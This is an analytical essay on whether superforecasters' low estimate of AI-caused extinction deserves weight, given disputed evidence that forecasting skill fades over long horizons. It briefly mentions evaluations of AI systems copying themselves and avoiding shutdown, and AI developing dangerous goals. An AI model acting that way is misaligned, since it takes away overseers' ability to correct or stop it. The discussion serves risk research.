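# Does forecasting skill fade too fast for superforecasters to be an authority on AI extinction risk?

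## What did superforecasters say about AI extinction, and why is their authority disputed?

Superforecasters are people researchers selected for their accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within about a year. In 2022, a group of them joined experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) to estimate threats to humanity up to 2100. According to a summary by Rose Hadshar and the organisers, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by then at 0.38%. The median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high.

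People give the lower figure special weight because of the forecasters' record. A common reply is that this record is no guide to forecasts so far ahead, because the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that forecasts are no better than chance beyond about five years. Tetlock also led the research that first identified superforecasters, and he worked on the XPT.

### The estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock runs with the economist Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, organised the tournament. In the table below, the AI figures come from Hadshar, and the figures for all causes combined come from the institute's 2023 post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

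| Median estimate for 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% (AI experts) |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% (experts in all fields) |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% (experts in all fields) |

Extinction here includes any fall in the human population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question and 30 answered the catastrophe question, compared with 88 superforecasters on each.

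Different numbers appear elsewhere. Some secondary pages give 3.9% as the AI experts' estimate of extinction, which does not match the Institute's own table. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger at one point recalls the AI figures as 6% and 1%. Those are the medians for extinction from any cause, and elsewhere in the interview he gives 3% and 0.38% for AI. Hadshar also reports 2% and 0.225%, but only for participants who answered a survey after the tournament.

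Hadshar writes that the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there must have been 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

For earlier dates, the superforecasters' median estimate of AI extinction risk was 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.03% by 2050, while the AI experts' medians were 0.02% and 1.1%. If we take the medians at face value, more than nine-tenths of the risk that superforecasters saw lies beyond 2050, at least 28 years after they made the forecast. Doubts about long-range skill therefore apply to nearly all of their 0.38% estimate.

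### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 in four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams. In the fourth, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Everyone answered the questions on extinction and catastrophe, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-range ones. Participants also wrote out their reasoning, voted on which teammates had given the most useful explanations, and could win cash for persuading others.

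The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. Karger says in the interview that the experts' median date for an advanced AI system was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. They disagreed more about what would follow. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. In the arguments that Hadshar collected, the sceptics held that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach people in remote places, and that humans would fight back. The worried side pointed to engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and systems that improve themselves, and added that an attack might need to succeed only once.

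Months of debate changed few people's minds. The superforecasters' estimate of the probability of AI extinction by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, while the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger puts little weight on that narrowing, since news during the tournament could have caused it. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account, concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views.

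They argue that people who weighed the evidence methodically should have moved closer to agreement. The result is less puzzling, they say, if participants were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, and did so more freely the further away an embarrassing outcome was. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. This evidence concerns the participants worried about AI, but everyone equally lacked feedback.

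### Scoring a forecast that nobody can check

A forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome. When the horizon is short, researchers can wait for the outcome and compute a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives a candidate an 80% chance of winning scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the candidate wins and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if the candidate loses. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question. A forecaster's record is the average of these scores over many questions.

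Brier scores would be of little help here, even to someone willing to wait until 2100. If humanity survives AI, a forecast of 0.38% will score about 0.00001 and a forecast of 3% will score 0.0009, both close to the perfect score of 0. If it doesn't, few people, if any, will be left to score the forecasts. Karger describes this as a general problem with rare events, because usually none of them happens and nobody can tell whether 1% or one in a million was the more accurate forecast. Most of what researchers know about getting good forecasts comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%.

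The Institute's survey of the public suggests that estimates of such small probabilities can be unstable. Respondents first gave a median of 2% for AI extinction by 2100. After the researchers showed them the probabilities of some known rare events, the same people gave one in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000. The second answer may not be better, because in a follow-up several people simply chose the lowest number offered. As of the 2024 interview, the Institute had not tried this on superforecasters or experts, who are more used to probabilities and may give more stable answers.

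For questions that ran past 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring to reward careful work. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed this method for questions with no checkable answer. An organiser splits forecasters with strong records into separate groups and asks each forecaster to predict the other group's median forecast. The organiser can pay people according to how close they came as soon as all the forecasts are in.

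Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other might guess at each other's answers instead of studying the question. Karger and colleagues address this concern with an example. Anna, Bob and Charlie must forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three settle on any one of these numbers, none of them gains by switching, so zero is as stable an answer as 500 million. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious modelling, and everyone believes that serious modelling leads to the same number, they can be sure of matching only by doing it too.

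A small model makes the reasoning more exact. Each forecaster has a private estimate of the true value θ and submits a forecast *f* so as to maximise

−α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *f̄*)² − *C*(*e*)

Here *f̄* is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth for its own sake, π is the size of the prize, and *C*(*e*) is the cost of effort *e*. The best choice is a weighted average of what the forecaster expects the truth to be and what the forecaster expects others to say:

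*f* = (α E[θ] + π E[*f̄*]) / (α + π)

The model assumes that everybody's private estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. A forecaster's best guess of the others' estimates is then also their best guess of the truth, so reporting it honestly is the best strategy. A larger prize also gives forecasters more reason to work on making their estimates precise.

That assumption matters because, if a group leans one way and its members know it, the prize rewards them for leaning the same way. Karger and colleagues recognize this danger and propose recruiting forecasters with strong track records, whom others will not expect to be biased. This remedy is close to circular for extinction by 2100, because those track records are short-range and the dispute is about whether they carry over to longer ranges.

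The experimental support for reciprocal scoring is also short-range. In early June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, for 30 June. One group competed for prizes based on Brier scores, and another for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring). On the main measure the two groups did equally well, and both beat a third group whose prizes did not depend on accuracy. This is decent evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder when they forecast less than four weeks ahead.

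In the XPT, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. Those who predicted the others best tended to give lower estimates of risk. The median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters at this task, and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, who were only five people. If people who predict other forecasters well are also more accurate over the long range, this favours the low estimates. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters did better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may just know how the others think.

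### The argument from fading skill

There is no outcome to check superforecasters' AI extinction forecasts against, only an indirect substitute. The case for deferring to them therefore relies heavily on their earlier record, which is disputed.

1. Superforecasters earned their standing on short-range questions.
2. Forecasting skill falls to about chance within some five years.
3. Extinction by 2100 was, in 2022, a question with a horizon of 78 years.
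4. So the superforecasters' record gives no reason to trust their figure.
5. The true risk is therefore higher than they said.

Many people who make the argument stop at step 4. Both sides accept steps 1 and 3, and the organisers were open about the difficulty. Hadshar notes that nobody had evaluated superforecasters over such a timeframe before. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, which recommends reciprocal scoring for these questions, acknowledges that the gains in information might be limited to a planning horizon of one to five years. Step 2 is stronger because it states a finding rather than a possibility. People usually trace that finding to *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock's 2005 book on expert forecasts, and the argument needs it to hold for superforecasters too.

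Step 4 is only about the superforecasters' track record. Someone who accepts it can still be persuaded by their arguments, such as how hard it would be to reach every remote settlement, but has to judge those arguments on their merits. There could also be other reasons to listen to superforecasters. For example, Hadshar suggests that they may be less prone to groupthink than specialists in a field.

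Step 5 does not follow from the first four steps. Accepting step 4 means disregarding the superforecasters' 0.38% and returning to whatever one would have believed without it. Step 5 claims that the superforecasters erred in a particular direction, which a loss of skill does not establish. In the interview, Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies somewhere between the two groups. If people in general cannot tell one in a million from 1%, both medians could be too high.

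So step 5 needs a further premise. One candidate is that the experts' 3% stays credible over 78 years although the superforecasters' 0.38% does not. Another, from a commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, is that the forecasting group Samotsvety and the forecasting platform Metaculus had both done very well in recent contests, and both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter conceded that the sample was tiny and confounded. Those contests were also short-range, so counting them as evidence about 2100 requires giving up step 4.

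## Did Tetlock find that forecasts are no better than chance beyond five years?

Tetlock did not find this. *Expert Political Judgment* (EPJ), the 2005 book people usually cite for the claim, has almost no results for forecasts more than five years ahead. It reports a modest drop in experts' accuracy between forecasts of one or two years and forecasts of three to five. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored some of the EPJ project's 25-year forecasts and found that they still beat simple baselines. But those forecasts covered fairly predictable subjects, and the people who made them were not superforecasters.

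### How the claim grew

EPJ ran from 1984 to 2004. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that on a typical question, participants rated the likelihood of three outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position. Experts barely did better than random guessing, which meant giving each outcome a one-in-three chance.

Tetlock and Gardner, in *Superforecasting* (2015), wrote that experts did best on questions about the next year and that their accuracy then fell, "approaching the dart-throwing-chimpanzee level three to five years out". Later in the book, Tetlock wrote that accuracy in EPJ "declined toward chance five years out", a passage Luke Muehlhauser reproduces in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. A *Foreign Policy* article that Tetlock co-wrote, quoted in Farnam Street's *The truth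 is that prediction is hard, often impossible*, puts most experts "only marginally" ahead of the chimps at five years.

In all three versions, experts do slightly better than chance. The business publication Commoncog's *Five Takeaways on Predictions (For The New Decade)* (2019) instead lists as its first takeaway that predictions more than five years out are no better than chance. It attributes this to both the Good Judgment Project (GJP) and EPJ. But the GJP lasted only four years, so it could not have tested a five-year forecast.

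Tetlock and Gardner complain that repeated retelling turned the EPJ results into "all expert forecasts are useless", which they call nonsense. But Tetlock is partly responsible for the stronger reading. In the passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, he also wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the very obvious and occasional lucky hits. EPJ had hardly any ten-year results at the time, so it could not have supplied much evidence either way. Tetlock and colleagues now write that EPJ did not show that forecasting beyond three or five years is futile, and that it "presented no data bearing directly on that controversy".

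### The size of the drop in EPJ

Muehlhauser learned from Tetlock that "short-term" in the book meant one to two years. "Long-term" usually meant three to five years, plus a few ten-year forecasts that had come due, but no 25-year forecast had come due. Muehlhauser also found that the difference in accuracy between short-term and long-term forecasts was smaller than he had assumed when he first heard the claim.

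Tetlock used two scores. Calibration error reflects how far the stated probabilities are from actual frequencies, so lower is better. Discrimination reflects how well a forecaster separates what happens from what doesn't, so higher is better. The non-experts in the table were people forecasting outside their own field.

| EPJ forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 0.023 | 0.027 |
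| Experts, long-term | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Non-experts, short-term | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Non-experts, long-term | 0.020 | 0.021 |

By the conversion Tetlock gives in the book, experts' forecasts captured about 16% of the variation in outcomes at short range and about 13% at long range. The typical gap between their probabilities and the actual frequencies grew from about 15 percentage points to 16. Non-experts' calibration was better at long range than at short range.

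Combining the two scores helps explain why so small a change can be described as a decline toward chance. A Brier score equals calibration error, plus a term for how uncertain the outcomes are, minus discrimination. A forecaster who always quoted the correct base rate (how often that kind of outcome occurs) would have zero calibration error and zero discrimination. Experts beat this forecaster by 0.004 at short range, where their discrimination was 0.027 and their calibration error 0.023, and lost by 0.005 at long range. Non-experts went from losing by 0.001 to winning by 0.001. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody knows the exact base rates in advance, but all the margins are tiny. Experts were close to the baseline even at short range, so they had little skill to lose.

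Muehlhauser also looked for other evidence on forecasts of ten years or more, but mostly found records that nobody could score, because forecasters had rarely stated probabilities and many of their predictions were too vague to check. In 1964, for instance, someone predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of several hundred old forecasts, but it also had problems. For example, its analysts treated a 1975 forecast about which deep-space antennas would be operating in 1985 as a forecast of when they would first operate. They marked it wrong by 13 years because the antennas had already been in place in 1972. He concluded that these exercises tell us little about whether long-range forecasting works.

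### What the Good Judgment Project measured

Muehlhauser says most GJP forecasts had horizons of one to six months, and he thinks we can learn little from them about forecasts of ten years or more. He reproduces one relevant chart, from an unpublished report on the project's fourth year. It covers forecasts from the project's second to fourth years, made up to about 375 days before a question closed.

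The chart measures accuracy with AUC, short for "area under the curve". If we pick at random one event that happened and one that didn't, AUC is the probability that the forecaster rated the first as more likely. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

At about 375 days, ordinary forecasters were close to 0.5. Superforecasters were well above 0.5 and about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that over all four years of the tournament, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

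In the GJP, the accuracy of ordinary forecasters, but not superforecasters, fell to about chance at a horizon of about a year. Muehlhauser writes that extending the superforecasters' curve gives a result at least compatible with a fairly slow decline over longer horizons. That is a long extrapolation, and the far end of the chart probably reflects only a small share of the questions, since most were much shorter than a year.

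### Why accuracy curves can mislead

Many forecasting questions are about whether something will happen by a fixed date. These questions become easier as the date approaches, even if the forecaster learns nothing, because less time is left for it to happen.

Suppose forecasters are predicting whether an earthquake will strike before a deadline, and the chance of one is 0.1% each day. A forecaster who knows only this daily risk should put the probability at 31% (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵) with 365 days left, and at 3% (1 − 0.999³⁰) with 30 days left if none has struck by then. The expected Brier score of a well-calibrated forecast *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), so it improves from 0.21 to 0.03. The forecaster looks seven times as accurate a month before the deadline as a year before, but is no better at predicting whether an earthquake will strike on any particular day.

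AUC is less vulnerable to this, because it depends only on how forecasters rank events. But it will also rise towards the deadline if some of the events have already happened and forecasters can look them up. It's unclear how much of the GJP chart this explains. The effect makes late forecasts look better, so it cannot explain why superforecasters did nearly as well at 375 days as at 125.

Accuracy at each horizon also depends on the questions asked. Forecasts of coin tosses would have an AUC of 0.5 at every horizon, and forecasts of whether the sun will still exist would score almost perfectly for millions of years. The GJP's questions were hard because, according to Kokotajlo, the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. We therefore can't use a curve based on those questions to work out how many years ahead people can forecast in general.

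niplav's *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* analysed about 45,000 predictions from each of two public forecasting websites, PredictionBook and Metaculus, with horizons from a day to ten years. When people forecast the same question at different times, the later forecasts were generally more accurate. But questions with longer horizons did not get worse forecasts than questions with shorter ones. The correlation between a question's horizon and its Brier score was −0.01 on Metaculus and −0.05 on PredictionBook, meaning that questions with longer horizons had slightly better scores.

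The likely reason is that people ask different kinds of questions about the next decade than about next week, and the longer-range ones may be easier. niplav warns that this pattern may not hold over longer periods, since slow-moving systems that are predictable for ten years can become nearly random over several decades or centuries.

niplav also tried to estimate the horizon at which forecasts become no better than chance. For all PredictionBook forecasts together, one type of curve gave 18 years and another gave 75 days. Other ways of grouping the data gave answers from less than a day to more than 10²⁰ years. Nobody could get a five-year limit out of these data with any confidence.

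### Forecasts scored after 25 years

The best direct evidence comes from a side project within EPJ. In 1988, Tetlock asked 13 people how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he asked 34 people the same question and also asked about changes to national borders, including successful secessions. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

Tetlock and colleagues counted participants as experts if they had worked or published on the topic. There were four proliferation experts in 1988 and eleven in 1997, along with nine experts on borders. The others were well-educated generalists.

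The researchers compared the forecasts with two baselines. One always predicted no change, and the other always used the actual base rate for that topic and horizon, which nobody could have known at the time. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Topic and horizon | Cases that changed | "No change" | Base rate | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
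| Proliferation, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At five years, the proliferation experts only tied with the baselines. Hardly any country changed its status in that time, so a forecast of "no change" was hard to beat. The experts easily beat the baselines at 10 and 25 years, which is the opposite of what we would expect if skill disappeared after five. Their forecasts became less accurate over longer periods, but the baselines got worse much faster.

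Skill did fade on border questions. Forecasters' error was a third lower than the base-rate rule's at five years, but only about an eighth lower at 25 years. Their error grew 2.5 times as fast as on proliferation questions, and the experts did no better than the non-experts.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in the follow-up *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, found the same pattern using AUC. Between 5 and 25 years, AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.97 for proliferation experts and from 0.93 to 0.89 for non-experts. On borders, it fell from 0.86 to 0.75. All of these scores are far above 0.5, the AUC expected from chance.

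Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, suggests that expertise helped with nuclear weapons but not with borders because nuclear weapons are so technical that a well-informed outsider can miss important things, such as how difficult they are to build, while border disputes are easier for a generalist to understand. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, whose comments Tetlock and colleagues discuss, argues that long-range forecasting depends on how regular the causes are. States need certain technology and motives to build a bomb, whereas borders change for many unrelated reasons. He thinks expertise helps most when the causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone already knows them.

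The proliferation result depends on very few events, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in the period. The researchers counted five changes among 42 cases because they had asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years. On average, experts gave these three countries a 71% to 75% chance over 25 years, compared with 51% to 54% from non-experts. The experts also gave Iran 52%, and it had not declared itself a nuclear power by 2022. But they would still have beaten the non-experts if it had.

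### What the 25-year results can support

Tetlock and colleagues also projected forecasters' error beyond 25 years, using a log-logistic curve:

BrS(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/α)^(−β))

Here BrS(*t*) is the Brier score at a horizon of *t* years, α is the horizon at which it reaches 0.5, and β controls the shape of the curve. Error starts at zero, on the assumption that forecasters know the present state of the world. On this projection, both groups would still beat a 50% guess on proliferation after 100 years, and the experts would do so comfortably. On borders, both groups' accuracy would fall to that of a 50% guess just after 50 years.

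A 50% guess is very easy to beat when events are rare. It scores 0.25 whatever happens, while someone who said "no change" for every country on the proliferation list would have scored 0.12 over 25 years. If countries went on acquiring nuclear weapons at the same rate, about 23% of cases would change within 50 years. A forecaster who gave that figure every time would score about 0.17 without any idea which countries were likely to acquire them.

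The curve also always rises towards 1, the score of someone who is completely certain and always wrong, so every group must eventually fall behind a 50% guess. Real forecasters who ran out of knowledge could go back to the base rate, and their error would level off. The curve was fitted to only three horizons, so its projections to 50 and 100 years are more of an illustration than a finding.

The researchers acknowledge that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a better chance, and that sceptics can attribute the success to easy questions in a quiet period of history. They partly answer this objection by counting only the harder cases, such as the three countries that acquired nuclear weapons. Proliferation experts still did better than non-experts on these, but the samples were small, and participants had only about a minute per country.

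The answer scale makes the results especially hard to apply to AI extinction. Participants could answer only in steps of 0.1 from 0 to 1, and had instructions to choose 0 if the probability seemed closer to 0 than to 0.1. As a result, 65% of all answers were 0. The rounding made little difference to the Brier scores, but it would have turned both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% into 0. The study therefore offers no evidence about whether people can tell such small probabilities apart, at 25 years or at five.

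### Superforecasters at ten years or more

Superforecasters appear to have no published scores on forecasts of ten years or more. The GJP began in 2011 and identified its first superforecasters from a year of results, so their ten-year forecasts could not have come due until about 2022. Tetlock and colleagues cite research suggesting that selecting superforecasters improves accuracy by 25% to 40%, but note that this research covered only short-range forecasts.

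The evidence people cite for the second step of the argument from fading skill therefore doesn't support it. Superforecasters' long-range skill is untested, but nobody has shown that they have none.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that resolved by mid-2025, up to about three years after the forecasts. Overall, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate.

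## What does the forecasters' record on AI since 2022 show?

AI has advanced faster since 2022 than superforecasters expected, and domain experts' forecasts were closer. But the participants who forecast most accurately over the tournament's first three years did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of risk by 2100 than the rest. These early results therefore can't substitute for the long-range record that superforecasters lack. A separate project in 2023 suggests this is because the two sides disagree less about whether powerful AI is coming than about what will happen once it arrives.

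### Forecasts of AI progress

Four of the 38 resolved questions concerned well-known tests of AI. MATH has competition-style mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

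| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The results surprised the experts too, but superforecasters did worse on all four. The ratio is a rough measure of how strongly each result favours the experts' view of AI progress. If the four results were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But the same advances in language models drove all four, so anyone who underestimated those advances would probably get all four wrong. Together, the results probably favour the experts by much less than 65 to 1, and perhaps by not much more than a single result does.

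Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress in other forecasting exercises. Between 2021 and 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from machine learning researchers and superforecasters, and both groups guessed too low. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, while the superforecasters kept underestimating the scores. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

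Some forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that AI was improving at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. By July 2026 they had raised that estimate to about 75%.

### Accuracy on all subjects together

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts did so by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

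In both fields, superforecasters expected slower technological change than experts did. This made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate. Their errors on AI may come from a general expectation that things change slowly, which is often a good rule, rather than from a special difficulty with AI.

Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

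However, individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The Institute says this is because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat predicting no change, but none that they beat extending the trend.

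A defender of the argument from fading skill could find more support in this result than in anything in EPJ. If skill means beating a baseline, individual superforecasters showed none here, at a horizon of three years or less. But individual experts showed none either, so the result gives no reason to prefer the experts' extinction estimate of 3%. Both groups' extinction estimates are also medians, and medians did better than individuals. We also can't tell from these questions whether skill faded, because that would require comparing forecasts of similar questions at different horizons.

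### Short-range accuracy and views about 2100

The Institute had hoped to use accuracy on the early questions to judge whose long-range estimates to trust more. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Participants with better scores did not tend to give higher estimates of risk than those with worse scores. These results therefore don't support the argument that the superforecasters' 0.38% must be too low because they were wrong about AI, or the argument that it must be right because they are better forecasters.

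Skill and estimated risk could still be weakly correlated. A score based on a few dozen questions partly reflects luck, which makes the observed correlation smaller than the true one. If *r* is the true correlation between skill and estimated risk, and *s* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill, the observed correlation should be about *r*√*s*. For example, if a quarter of the variation comes from skill, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.1, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 169 participants.

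The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. The Institute's comparison of forecasts with real events does not show the same pattern among the most accurate forecasters. This makes it more likely that the first group's lower estimates came from familiarity with how other forecasters think.

One objection is that the accuracy scores include questions on hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, when only the AI questions matter for AI risk. On the AI questions, the group that gave higher estimates of risk was more accurate. This result matters more if the two groups disagree about risk because they expect AI to improve at different speeds.

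### An attempt to find the source of the disagreement

The Institute investigated this in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides work together to find out what would settle their dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The worried participants were all domain experts. They were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement, many of whom work on AI risk.

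The organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between the two groups was even wider than in the XPT. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the small change, at least among the sceptics, who spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the worried group. Both sides could also summarise each other's arguments well.

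Participants then looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's estimates of the risk as much as possible. Good cruxes are hard to find because a consistent forecaster's estimate already allows for both answers. For example, a worried forecaster might put the risk at 20% and think there is a 50% chance that researchers will discover a particular dangerous ability in AI systems by 2030. She would move to 30% if they did and 10% if they didn't, while a sceptic close to 0% would barely move either way. The gap between them would grow to 30 points or shrink to 10. On average it would stay at 20 points if her 50% is right, and fall only to 18 if the true chance is 40%.

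One of the participants' best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, resolving this question would on average close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair. Sceptics were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations of such abilities. The worried group would become less worried if several more years of progress produced none.

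Progress in many other AI capabilities did not seem to be a strong crux, nor did AI's near-term effects on the economy. This limits what we can infer from the missed forecasts on MATH or the Olympiad, because a sceptic can accept having been wrong about how soon AI would solve hard mathematics problems and still see little reason to change a forecast about extinction.

The two sides agreed that AI would become very powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be even for advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well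 society would respond.

The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group put the chance of a severe outcome at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. This question counted large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, so the longer period explains only part of why the estimates were closer. Many of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, so their 0.12% doesn't show that they thought AI was safe.

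AI experts have forecast AI progress better, but the importance of social responses also limits the authority this gives them. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's earlier essay predicting the course of AI. Its technical predictions mostly held up, but most of its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture did not.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

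Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts do. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public. One question concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that does two things:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
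- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both give an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Because these dates assume that it happens, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than to 50%.

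In the XPT, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. The 2026 survey used a different definition and different people, so the two sets of dates aren't directly comparable. Better evidence of a change comes from the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same LEAP question twice, about nine months apart. They rated the impact AI would have by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology as important as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, halving the difference between them.

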